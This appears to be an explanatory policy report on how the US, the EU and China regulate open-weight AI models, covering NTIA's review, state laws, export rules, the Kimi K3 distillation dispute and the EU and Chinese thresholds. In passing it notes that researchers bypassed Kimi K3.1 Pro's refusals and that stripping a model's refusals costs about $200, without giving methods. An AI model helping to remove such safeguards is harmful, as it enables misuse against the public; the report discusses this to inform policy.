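The US government has debated restricting open-weight models since 2023 but has not restricted them. President Biden's administration chose in 2024 to monitor the risks, and President Trump's encouraged open models in 2025. Kimi K3 revived the debate in July 2026, partly because the best open models by then came from China.

More than 270 companies and organisations then defended open weights in a public letter. Anthropic did not sign it, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a ban but called for mandatory safety testing of all highly capable models. Such testing could constrain open models more than closed ones.

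### The federal review of 2023 and 2024

In *Executive Order 14110* (2023), President Biden asked the Commerce Department to study powerful models with widely available weights and recommend a policy. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) collected 332 public comments. In July 2024, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) recommended that the government monitor open models but not restrict them for now. The agency found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be.

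NTIA considered only marginal risks and benefits. It counted an effect only if it was greater than that of closed models, small models and other technologies such as search engines, and came from future releases rather than models already in circulation. The agency added that publishing another unsafe model was not wise just because some already existed.

NTIA compared three policies. Restricting weights might make biological weapons harder to develop and slow rival countries, but it would hamper safety research, push investment abroad and achieve little if other countries kept publishing. Promoting openness would help small companies and universities, but the government would learn less about emerging risks. NTIA preferred monitoring, which would cost public money but give officials time to hire experts and gather evidence, much of which a ban would have cut off.

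NTIA acknowledged that monitoring may produce proof that a capability is dangerous only after an open model has it. Its answer was to watch the best closed models for early signs and to measure the lag between closed and open models, which it called the "policymaking runway". That lag is now roughly four to eight months. NTIA's own review took about nine months, so a government that began a similar review when a closed model became dangerous would probably finish after open models had caught up.

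NTIA did not name a result that would trigger restrictions, but an appendix illustrates how officials might decide, using the risk that models let more people make a weapon. Officials would ask how much expertise someone still needs with a model's help, and how hard the materials are to get. They could then restrict either models (including open weights) or materials, or control the data that customers use to fine-tune closed models.

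| Source of materials | Average adult | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet | Any of the three | Any of the three | Any of the three | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal limits | Any of the three | Any of the three | Models or materials | Materials |
| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Any of the three | Any of the three | Models or materials | No action |
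| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | No action | No action |

The case for restricting models is stronger when misuse requires less expertise. Restricting models is the only response left where the law already tightly controls the materials. Based on the large laboratory trial of 2025, that year's models would not have belonged in the first column, because novices who used them were no more likely to finish the core work than novices who did not.

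NTIA stressed that the grid was only an example and admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks. In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any actions under it that conflicted with the new policy, according to the U.S. Code. CAISI has since done part of the monitoring NTIA wanted by testing DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM.

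### California's vetoed bill and the state laws that followed

The California legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) would have set binding rules for developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to assess whether a model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The act would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

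The bill set the same rules for open and closed models, but developers of open models would have found them harder to meet. It required developers to consider what other people might later do to a model, including removing its safeguards. Developers of open models could therefore hardly have relied on refusals as evidence of safety, and would have needed something like OpenAI's later worst-case test of gpt-oss.

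SB 1047 also had an unusually strict baseline. It excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, but not if the only other sources were models large enough to fall under the bill. A developer could not have justified releasing dangerous information on the grounds that a rival's equally large model already provided it. This would have removed one way for risk to increase gradually from release to release.

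Critics said the bill would discourage companies from sharing open-source software, according to CBS News. Some feared that open models would need a built-in "kill switch", but the bill required developers to be able to shut down only the models they controlled, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Developers' responsibility for changes other people made to their models was a more serious concern. Even so, the bill would not have covered Llama 3.1 405B, then Meta's largest open model, which was trained with less than half the threshold amount of computing.

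In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) objected that the bill ignored smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous, and so could give the public a false sense of security. He did not mention open source. Four months later, DeepSeek-R1 matched OpenAI's o1 in maths, although DeepSeek had trained the underlying model with about a thirtieth of the computing in the bill's threshold. This supported part of Newsom's argument by showing how poorly computing predicts ability, but it did not show that R1 was dangerous.

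California followed with a narrower law, *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. During drafting, legislators dropped independent audits and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The law has no exemption for open weights, and letting others copy and modify a model counts as deploying it.

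New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It requires them to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Neither state requires a licence to publish weights. Meta will have to explain how it manages the risks of its largest open models, while a small laboratory with an equally capable model may have much lighter duties. Incident reports will also contain less information about open models, because a developer cannot see how people use them on their own computers.

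### The export rule and the AI Action Plan

On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department announced the first export controls on model weights, which applied to closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* reported that open models were exempt. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, this is because US export regulations do not cover published software and technology.

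An American company would therefore have needed a licence to send a powerful closed model to a customer in Beijing, but not to publish the same weights for everyone, including that customer. The rule could keep a capability from a rival country only if the developer did not publish it. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, closed models less powerful than the best open model were also exempt, so each release of a stronger open model would have loosened the controls. The Trump administration began to rescind the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply.

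Two months later, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) included a section on encouraging open-source and open-weight AI. FedScoop quotes its argument that such models have "geostrategic" value because they could become global standards in some areas of business and in academic research. The plan also called for federal agencies to work with researchers on developing, adopting and evaluating AI, according to the Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source*.

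The geostrategic argument supports only American open models. By the same reasoning, Washington has cause for alarm if companies around the world standardise on Chinese models such as Qwen or Kimi.

### Kimi K3 and the accusations of distillation

In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, accused China of stealing American laboratories' intellectual property on an "industrial scale", according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The accusation concerned Chinese companies' distillation of American models.

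Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026) reported that the model rattled investors and led policymakers to raise the possibility of a crackdown on Chinese AI. The same month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction Chinese companies if it found that they had stolen intellectual property through distillation.

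Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese laboratories of large-scale training on closed models' outputs. The accusation does not establish that Kimi K3 in particular learned from an Anthropic model, or how much it gained if it did.

Similar wording in two models would be weak proof, because a developer can accidentally collect AI-written answers from the web, as DeepSeek said it had for V3. A closed developer's records could be more convincing if they showed, for example, many linked accounts sending systematic requests.

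The White House preferred bans on specific models to a blanket ban, according to a *New York Times* report summarised in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions on Chinese open weight*. The *Times* also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models. But David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, had publicly championed open weights, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*.

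A ban could make American companies less dependent on Chinese suppliers, but it would do little to stop criminals from using the models. NTIA had noted that the government could order model-sharing platforms to remove weights, but also that Mistral released Mixtral by torrent, beyond any platform's control.

### The July letter and Amodei's reply

Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) appeared on 24 July. The signatories asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to expand access to computing power for startups and researchers. They did not mention China or Moonshot. Nvidia, Meta and Palantir were among the first to sign, and Google and OpenAI joined that weekend. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, put the number of signatories at 235 on 2 August, and Microsoft counted more than 270 a day later.

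Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression, whether or not it published the weights. His second fear was that people would use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, a risk he thought could be higher with open models.

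Stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would address neither fear, Amodei argued. He wanted the government to keep advanced chips out of China, act against industrial-scale distillation and require safety tests. The two sides agree on more than the public quarrel suggested:

| Subject | Signatories of the letter | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Access | More organisations can build on advanced AI without training a model or paying top prices | Agrees |
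| Competition | Open weights create rivalry among developers, cloud companies and chipmakers, which lowers costs | Agrees for at least some uses |
| Safety through inspection | Many researchers can find faults and develop safeguards | Doubts that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop |
| Attack and defence | Defenders need models comparable to those attackers use | Thinks wide access could help attackers more, especially in biology |
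| Distillation | A legitimate technique; targeted measures should deal with unlawful copying | Agrees on targeted measures, and wants a crackdown on industrial-scale operations |
| Mandatory testing | Support evaluation, but do not ask for compulsory tests | Wants compulsory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed |

Both sides also accept that a developer cannot withdraw weights after release.

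### How the evidence bears on the dispute

Open weights widen access and competition by letting companies use capable models without paying to train them from scratch. Airbnb runs its customer-service agent on Qwen, and the maker of the programming tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi. Qwen and Kimi are both Chinese, however, while the signatories presented open weights as a source of American leadership.

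Inspecting open weights is more useful for finding faults than for fixing them. Outside researchers showed how easily users could get around Kimi K3.1 Pro's refusals, and the experiments on filtering and tamper resistance required access to weights. But nobody can read a model's weights the way programmers read code, and repairing one copy does not change the others. These differences weaken the signatories' comparison with open-source software, where many programmers can read the code and repair a flaw.

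The evidence on hacking supports both sides. Hugging Face needed an open model to investigate the attack on its servers, which fits the signatories' argument. But GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before the fixes reached users.

In biology, Amodei argued that a sufficiently capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing a defence could take years. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid vaccines. The difference in timing is plausible, but the laboratory trials have not shown that models enable novices to make such weapons. Amodei was mainly concerned with future models, and he wanted tests to settle the question.

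Amodei argued that distillation lets Chinese companies build better models than their chip supply would otherwise allow, and can bring them within a few months of American ones. DeepSeek's small distilled models make this plausible, but they do not show how much of the leading Chinese models' performance comes from the outputs of American models. If much of it does, stopping distillation of American models would lengthen the lag and give defenders more time.

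The disagreement over mandatory testing matters most, because applying the same test to every model could still restrict open models more than closed ones. Suppose an open and a closed model are equally capable of helping with an attack, but the closed one has filters that block most such requests. If testers examine the closed model as its developer offers it, and the open model with the changes people are likely to make to it, the closed model may pass and the open one fail. If testers remove every safeguard first, both may fail. Amodei did not specify which test he wanted, what result would be acceptable or what should happen to a model that failed.

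Amodei opposes a ban on open weights "as a category", but his position would still allow blocking the most capable ones. A rule that applied only in the United States could hold back American open models while Moonshot and Z.ai kept publishing theirs. Amodei acknowledged that testing would need to be global to work, and thought China might cooperate because it also has reason to fear biological weapons.

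### What each side stands to gain

Many of the signatories make money when more people use open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Microsoft and Google sell access to them through their cloud services. Nvidia also has an interest in opposing the chip controls that Amodei wants. On the day Amodei replied, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to seek research and regulatory support for open models. Its founding members include SpaceXAI and Thinking Machines.

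Anthropic sells access to closed models, and cheap open ones limit what it can charge. Axios pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, which made it especially important to show they could make money. Controls on chips and distillation would slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors, whatever their effect on safety. Amodei wrote that he had never aimed to protect American companies from competition.

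OpenAI also sells mostly closed models, but it signed the letter, which did not commit it to publishing anything. If the *Times* report is accurate, OpenAI was seeking restrictions on Chinese models at the same time.

The report also seems to conflict with Amodei's statement, but both could be true, because Anthropic could have lobbied for measures against Chinese developers without asking for a ban on open weights. These interests are a good reason to check each side's claims, but they do not show whether the claims are right.

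### Views from outside the industry

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that restrictions are currently more dangerous than open models. It says a policy that favoured closed models would reduce competition, make American AI less competitive abroad and give the government more room to interfere with access to information. It accepts that using Chinese models in some infrastructure may raise valid concerns, but does not want those concerns to hinder American open models.

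Cato cites the Hugging Face break-in as an example of open models' flexibility, though it wrongly attributes the attack to Claude instead of OpenAI's models. Cato argues strongly for the benefits of openness but does not address what happens if a developer publishes a dangerous model and cannot withdraw it.

The blogger Scott Alexander took a neutral position in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He doubts that open weights will remain sustainable in the long term, but thinks campaigning for a ban now would waste political effort. He argues that governments tend to ignore a threat until something goes wrong and then act forcefully, so a serious hacking incident or a small biological attack would probably lead to a ban before anything much worse happened.

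The argument depends on AI making biological attacks slightly more deadly before it makes them vastly more deadly, which would provide a warning. Alexander admits that attacks are rare enough, and AI progress fast enough, that the warning might not come. Suppose attempts happen at random, once a year on average, and six months pass between a model that doubles an attack's effect and one that multiplies it by a thousand. The chance of no attempt in those six months is *e*<sup>−0.5</sup>, about 61%. Alexander expects AI to make attempts more frequent, which would lower that figure.

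A ban passed after the first disastrous attack also could not recall the models already in circulation. Waiting is therefore safest if those models cannot be used for a much worse attack.

### The debate after the letter

In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to create a framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models before release. At a meeting on 4 August, officials told AI companies that open models were exempt for now but might be included later, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. The government did not plan to publish the framework. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, accepted that there might be good reasons to keep the tests secret, but saw none for hiding how the programme worked. Without that information, a developer of open models outside the programme cannot easily tell what the government would consider too dangerous to publish.

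Two Republican House committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, later opened an investigation into companies' use of Chinese models and wrote to Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. A Reuters report in The Straits Times says that a federal website also used a Chinese model, made by Alibaba, to help people search proposed regulations, even though the FBI had accused the model's developer of copying Anthropic's technology.

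By late 2026 the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed requiring companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Three people told Reuters that the aim was to discourage companies from using the models without imposing new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule. The administration had still not restricted or punished any Chinese AI company.

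Disclosure could help customers who worry about censorship, security or dependence on China, but it would not affect criminals who run a model in private. Officials would also have to decide what counts as a Chinese model. Composer 2 is an American product built on Kimi, and Meta used Alibaba's models to help produce training data for Muse Spark.

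## How the European Union and China regulate published weights

The European Union has had binding rules for developers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025. China proposed export controls on its most advanced models on 16 October 2026. Neither bans open weights. The EU's AI Act exempts developers of many open models from some paperwork, but not if it presumes that a model poses a systemic risk because of the amount of computing used to train it. China's draft would require developers to get an export licence before first publishing the weights of one of its most advanced models, though the government promises to grant these licences almost automatically.

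The European and Chinese thresholds can classify the same model differently. Llama 3.1 405B is well above the European computing threshold but below both of China's numerical thresholds. Kimi K3 is above China's parameter threshold, but outsiders cannot tell whether it is above the European one.

### What the AI Act requires of open models

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, applies to any general-purpose model offered in the EU, wherever its developer is based. Uploading weights to a public site counts as offering the model. Developers have four basic duties:

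- keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model, and give it to regulators on request
- give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand its abilities and limits
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data

A developer based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from both kinds of documentation and need no representative, but they must still meet the duties on copyright and training data. This makes some sense, because people who have the weights can test the model but cannot work out from them what the developer trained it on.

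For a model to count as open source under the EU's AI Act, its developer must let anyone use, change and redistribute it, and must publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. The developer doesn't have to publish the training data or code. Mixtral can therefore qualify even though it did not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition.

The European Commission explained which licences qualify in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A licence may require users to credit the developer and may contain narrow safety restrictions. It does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, restricts use by companies with more than a certain number of users, or requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses. The guidelines also rule out models that are free for some users but not others.

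Apache 2.0 and the MIT License pass this test, so Mixtral, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss have suitable licences. Meta's Llama licences appear to fail because of their limit of 700 million monthly users. The Kimi K3 licence appears to fail too, because large companies that sell access to the model need a separate agreement with Moonshot. Mistral Large 4 and Muse Spark Open have similar conditions. Several of the most capable open models of 2026 therefore probably get no exemption, whatever their level of risk.

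### When a model is presumed to pose a systemic risk

A model also loses the exemption if it poses a systemic risk, which the act defines as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as its number of parameters, benchmark results and number of users.

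The developer of such a model must evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Protecting against theft makes little sense once anyone can download the weights. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, the commitment to secure a model's weights ends when the developer publishes them.

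The act does not set a level of risk at which a developer must keep the weights private. Under the code, each developer defines what level of risk it considers acceptable, much as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, but it now has to explain its decision to a regulator, which can disagree. Mistral signed the code in 2025. Meta refused to, but still has to comply with the act.

### What the EU can enforce

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025. Under the act's timetable, the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

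Developers of models that were on the European market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This extension covers the existing releases of Mixtral and Llama 3.1 405B. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026 and has no grace period.

### When someone who changes a model becomes responsible for it

People who download open models often fine-tune them. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a change to a model uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original, whoever makes the change becomes the model's provider and takes on a provider's duties. Those duties cover only the change. If the computing used to train the original is unknown, the threshold is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for other general-purpose models.

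Very few people will reach this limit. For Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a third is 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup>. With the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token, that is enough to train the model on another:

$$\frac{1.3 \times 10^{25}}{6 \times 4.05 \times 10^{11}} \approx 5.2\ \text{trillion tokens}$$

The rule spares a small company that adapts a model to its own documents from having to document the whole model. But it also doesn't cover removing a model's refusals, the change that matters most for misuse. Gopal and colleagues' estimates put a third of Llama 2 70B's training cost at $1 million or more, and the cost of removing its refusals at about $200. Someone who publishes a version without refusals therefore doesn't become a provider under this rule, although criminal law or other rules may still apply.

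Under the guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU market and another company builds the model into a product it sells there, the second company counts as the model's provider.

### China's three thresholds

China's draft would change its export controls. Since 2001 the government has kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The Ministry of Commerce's *Announcement No. 48* (2026), issued jointly with the Ministry of Science and Technology, proposes adding 40 technologies, 23 in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power.

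Companies would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three conditions:

- It was trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's ten best at the time of export.

Core technology includes the weights, important intermediate versions saved during training, source code, architecture designs, and methods for training the model or running it faster. A developer might need a licence even to share only its training methods with a foreign partner.

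The newsletter ChinaTalk (2026) notes that the computing threshold matches the one in Biden's executive order and California's SB 53. The threshold had little practical effect in China when the draft appeared. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's estimates that no released Chinese model had reached 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and that the largest training runs used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Only four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, had more than two trillion parameters. DeepSeek and Z.ai had none, but ChinaTalk expected their next models to be that large.

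The top-ten condition is much harder to apply. According to ChinaTalk, a model could need a licence if it ranks in the top ten for overall performance, a specialised ability, number of calls worldwide, safety or training efficiency. The draft doesn't name a ranking organisation, and rankings often disagree. If officials accepted OpenRouter's data, for example, the six Chinese models among its nine most used in late November would qualify, including cheap ones that are not close to the frontier.

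A new model also has no public ranking until people have tested it. DeepSeek-R1, which was below both numerical thresholds, reached the top of Chatbot Arena only after its release, so officials could not have used that ranking to decide whether it needed a licence. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service first, which gave ranking sites time to test it. The condition may therefore affect developers more if they release their models in stages, as safety researchers recommend.

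### Other AI technologies in the draft

Some of the proposed controls depend on a model's training data. Companies could not export models that provide services if they were trained on "core data", the category Chinese law protects most strictly. They would need a licence to export models trained on "important data". In *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) explains that this could apply even if the data never leave China, because the weights do. There would be exceptions if the important data are lawfully public, or if they make up no more than 0.1% of the training data and the developer meets further conditions, such as preventing the model from reproducing them.

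Other entries in the draft would ban the export of certain AI technologies for generating malicious code and altering it to avoid detection. AI-assisted methods for finding software flaws would need a licence if they met specified benchmarks, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). These entries address misuse more directly than a parameter count does. It is less clear how officials would apply them to a general-purpose model such as GLM-5.3, which can find flaws and write attacks but also does ordinary programming.

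### Services, published weights and automatic licences

Whether a company needs a licence would also depend on how it supplies the model. The table follows the ministry's explanation, as summarised in Greenberg Traurig's *China’s Proposed Biopharma And AI Technology Export Controls* (2026).

| How a Chinese company supplies a restricted model abroad | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Through an API, app or website | No licence needed |
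| As a "lightweight" version on the user's own device | No licence needed |
| On the developer's own cloud servers abroad | Licence, automatic where officials consider the risk controllable |
| By giving the weights to a foreign customer | Licence |
| By publishing the weights for the first time | Licence, with automatic approval proposed |
| By sharing weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

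Under the Chinese draft, Alibaba would need a licence to publish the weights of Qwen4-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, but not to keep selling access to the model. The American export rule of January 2025, by contrast, would have covered closed weights and exempted published ones.

The Chinese government says it wants to encourage open source. The ministry promises that automatic licensing will essentially let exports proceed once a company applies. But Greenberg Traurig notes that the government has yet to define the procedure or who is eligible. The term "lightweight" is also undefined. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, said the new requirements could delay or prevent partnerships between Chinese developers and foreign cloud companies.

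Even a licence that officials grant automatically requires the developer to tell the government what it is about to publish, and the government could later make approval slower or harder to get without a new law. In July 2026 Chinese officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about a stronger measure, restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

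### Registration since October

One part of the announcement took effect at once. Until the final catalogue comes into force, companies must register any export of the listed technologies with the ministry in advance. The rule also covers exports that were under way on 16 October. Companies must register if they transfer ownership of a technology abroad, license it for use abroad or come under foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases.

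Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe registration, which is not a licence, as a way for the government to learn what companies are exporting and to guard against possible risks. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with such a system. It also notes that the registration form has a space for exports made without a contract, which may be meant for open releases.

DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, were the first companies reported to have completed the process. On 22 October, six days after the announcement, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster wrote that both had completed registration and "the procedures for open-sourcing and authorising overseas use", according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). Neither company immediately replied to requests for comment, according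 to a Reuters report in The Standard. The post suggests that officials can clear a release within days, but it was meant to reassure the industry, so it is weak evidence of how they would treat a more sensitive model.

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. The new system did not prevent the release, although the model has nearly three trillion parameters, which puts it over the proposed limit.

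The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. On 17 November, *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), a Global Times opinion piece by a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, still described the measures as proposed, as did Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) on 3 December. Registration remains the only requirement in force. Weights that are already public will be exempt, which in ChinaTalk's view gives developers a reason to release large models quickly, before the rule is final.

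### Three models under both systems

The computing behind two of the three models has to be estimated. Mistral never disclosed how much text it used for Mixtral. If Mixtral trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, as Llama 3.1 405B did, its 12.9 billion active parameters give:

$$6 \times (1.29 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) \approx 1.2 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

That is probably too high for a model from 2023. In any case, Mixtral would have needed about 129 trillion tokens to reach the European threshold.

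If nearly all of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters are in the experts, the model has about 50 billion active parameters, because it uses 16 of 896 experts for each token. Training it on 15.6 trillion tokens would then have taken 4.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, less than half the European threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. Training it on 33 trillion would have reached the threshold. Epoch AI's figure for the largest Chinese training runs, 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, is a reasonable upper limit. This estimate leaves out computing used for fine-tuning and for producing synthetic training data, which the act also counts.

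The table shows what would happen if each developer released its model for the first time today. China's rules would apply only to technology leaving China, so the Chinese results for Mixtral and Llama are hypothetical.

| | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 3.1 405B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 46.7 billion | 405 billion | 2.8 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> or less | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
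| EU: licence qualifies as open source | Yes | No | No |
| EU: over 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | No | Yes | Uncertain |
| EU: duties | Copyright policy and data summary | All basic duties, plus risk assessment, testing, incident reports and security | All basic duties, and those for systemic risk if over the threshold or designated |
| China: 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | No | No | No |
| China: two trillion parameters | No | No | Yes |
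| China: top ten at export | No | No | Not needed, since the model already qualifies |
| China: result | No licence | No licence | Licence, with automatic approval proposed |

Whether a model ranks in the top ten depends on the date. Mixtral and Llama 3.1 405B were both near the top of Epoch AI's index when they came out, so they might have needed a Chinese licence then, but neither would now. Fixed numerical thresholds cover more ordinary models as the technology advances. The Commission can amend its threshold to account for this, and the Chinese ministries say they will remove outdated technologies from the catalogue.

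### Why parameters and computing disagree

Kimi K3 has seven times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B but took at most about half as much computing to train. The reason is that training compute depends on the parameters a model uses for each token, while China's limit counts all the parameters it stores. If a model has *N* parameters in total and uses a share *a* of them per token, training it on *D* tokens takes:

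$$C \approx 6 \times a \times N \times D$$

In a dense model such as Llama, *a* is 1. A dense model with two trillion parameters would reach China's computing threshold after training on 8.3 trillion tokens, about half as many as Llama trained on, so the two limits would often cover the same models. A mixture of experts of the same size that uses one fifty-sixth of its parameters, as Kimi K3 roughly does, would reach the threshold only after 467 trillion tokens, so the parameter limit nearly always determines whether a model of this kind is covered.

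ChinaTalk argues that measuring models by training compute makes mixture-of-experts models look weaker than they are, and that total parameters are a better guide to the Chinese frontier. Total parameters are a reasonable way to compare Chinese models of the same generation, but they are less reliable more generally. Mixtral stores more than three times as many parameters as it uses for each token, but it was not three times as capable as a dense model with the same training compute. A developer can also avoid a two-trillion-parameter threshold by keeping a model just below it.

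Z.ai says that its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, is as capable as models with two trillion to three trillion, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. At that size, GLM-5.4 would need a licence only if it made the top ten. Its planned successor, GLM-5.5, has roughly three trillion parameters and would need one whatever its rank.

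Neither threshold measures danger, and Newsom's objection to SB 1047, that smaller, specialised models may be just as dangerous, applies to both. Their advantage is that developers know in advance whether a model will cross them, which they could not know with a ranking or a broad test of capability. Outsiders can check a parameter count by downloading the files, but they cannot check how much computing was used to train the model, so Kimi K3's position under European law depends on information that Moonshot holds.

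### Safety, transparency and control of technology

The AI Act is a product-safety law with strong transparency requirements. It is meant to make developers tell regulators, copyright holders and other companies what is in a model, and to make developers of the largest models look for serious risks. The same duties apply to French, American and Chinese companies.

China's draft covers exports. The ministry gives security reasons, including the risk that AI-generated malicious code could reach criminals or be used against government systems and critical infrastructure. ChinaTalk classifies the controls on large models as mainly protecting intellectual property, but adds that Xi Jinping treats that aim and security as connected. The draft supports ChinaTalk's interpretation. It exempts online access, which lets customers use a model without receiving its weights. This exemption makes more sense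 if the main worry is foreign rivals acquiring Chinese technology than if it is misuse by people abroad. If misuse were the main worry, it would also be odd to leave approval of open releases nearly automatic, because an open release removes the developer's control.

If an open model were dangerous, the EU could require tests and explanations from its developer and fine a developer that did not provide them, but it has no system for approving each release beforehand. China would have such a system, but thresholds for size, computing and rank would determine which large models needed approval, and the proposed route for open releases leaves little time for anyone to examine the model.

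China's decisions may matter more to the rest of the world, because the most capable open models are Chinese. If officials stopped approving open releases above two trillion parameters, the lag between open and closed models would probably grow, but users outside China would lose access to the best models they can run themselves. European law can also affect Chinese releases, but fines are less effective against developers that do little business in Europe.

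### Copies already downloaded

Neither system can recall published weights. China's draft excludes technology that is already public, including Kimi K3, whose weights have been public since July. Shivam notes that the draft does not in itself require anyone to stop using a Chinese model they have downloaded. Greenberg Traurig stresses that a first release does not count as already public, so the government can stop a model only before that release.

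The Commission can require a developer to withdraw a model from the European market. If it did so with Kimi K3, Moonshot could delete its official files and stop offering the service in Europe. Regulators could easily find companies that build the model into their products and could act against products that broke other parts of the act, but private copies would be unaffected.

The EU requires developers of models with systemic risk to keep assessing them after release and to report serious incidents, which could influence the decision on the next model. But for open weights, those reports depend on victims, researchers or the police telling the developer what happened.
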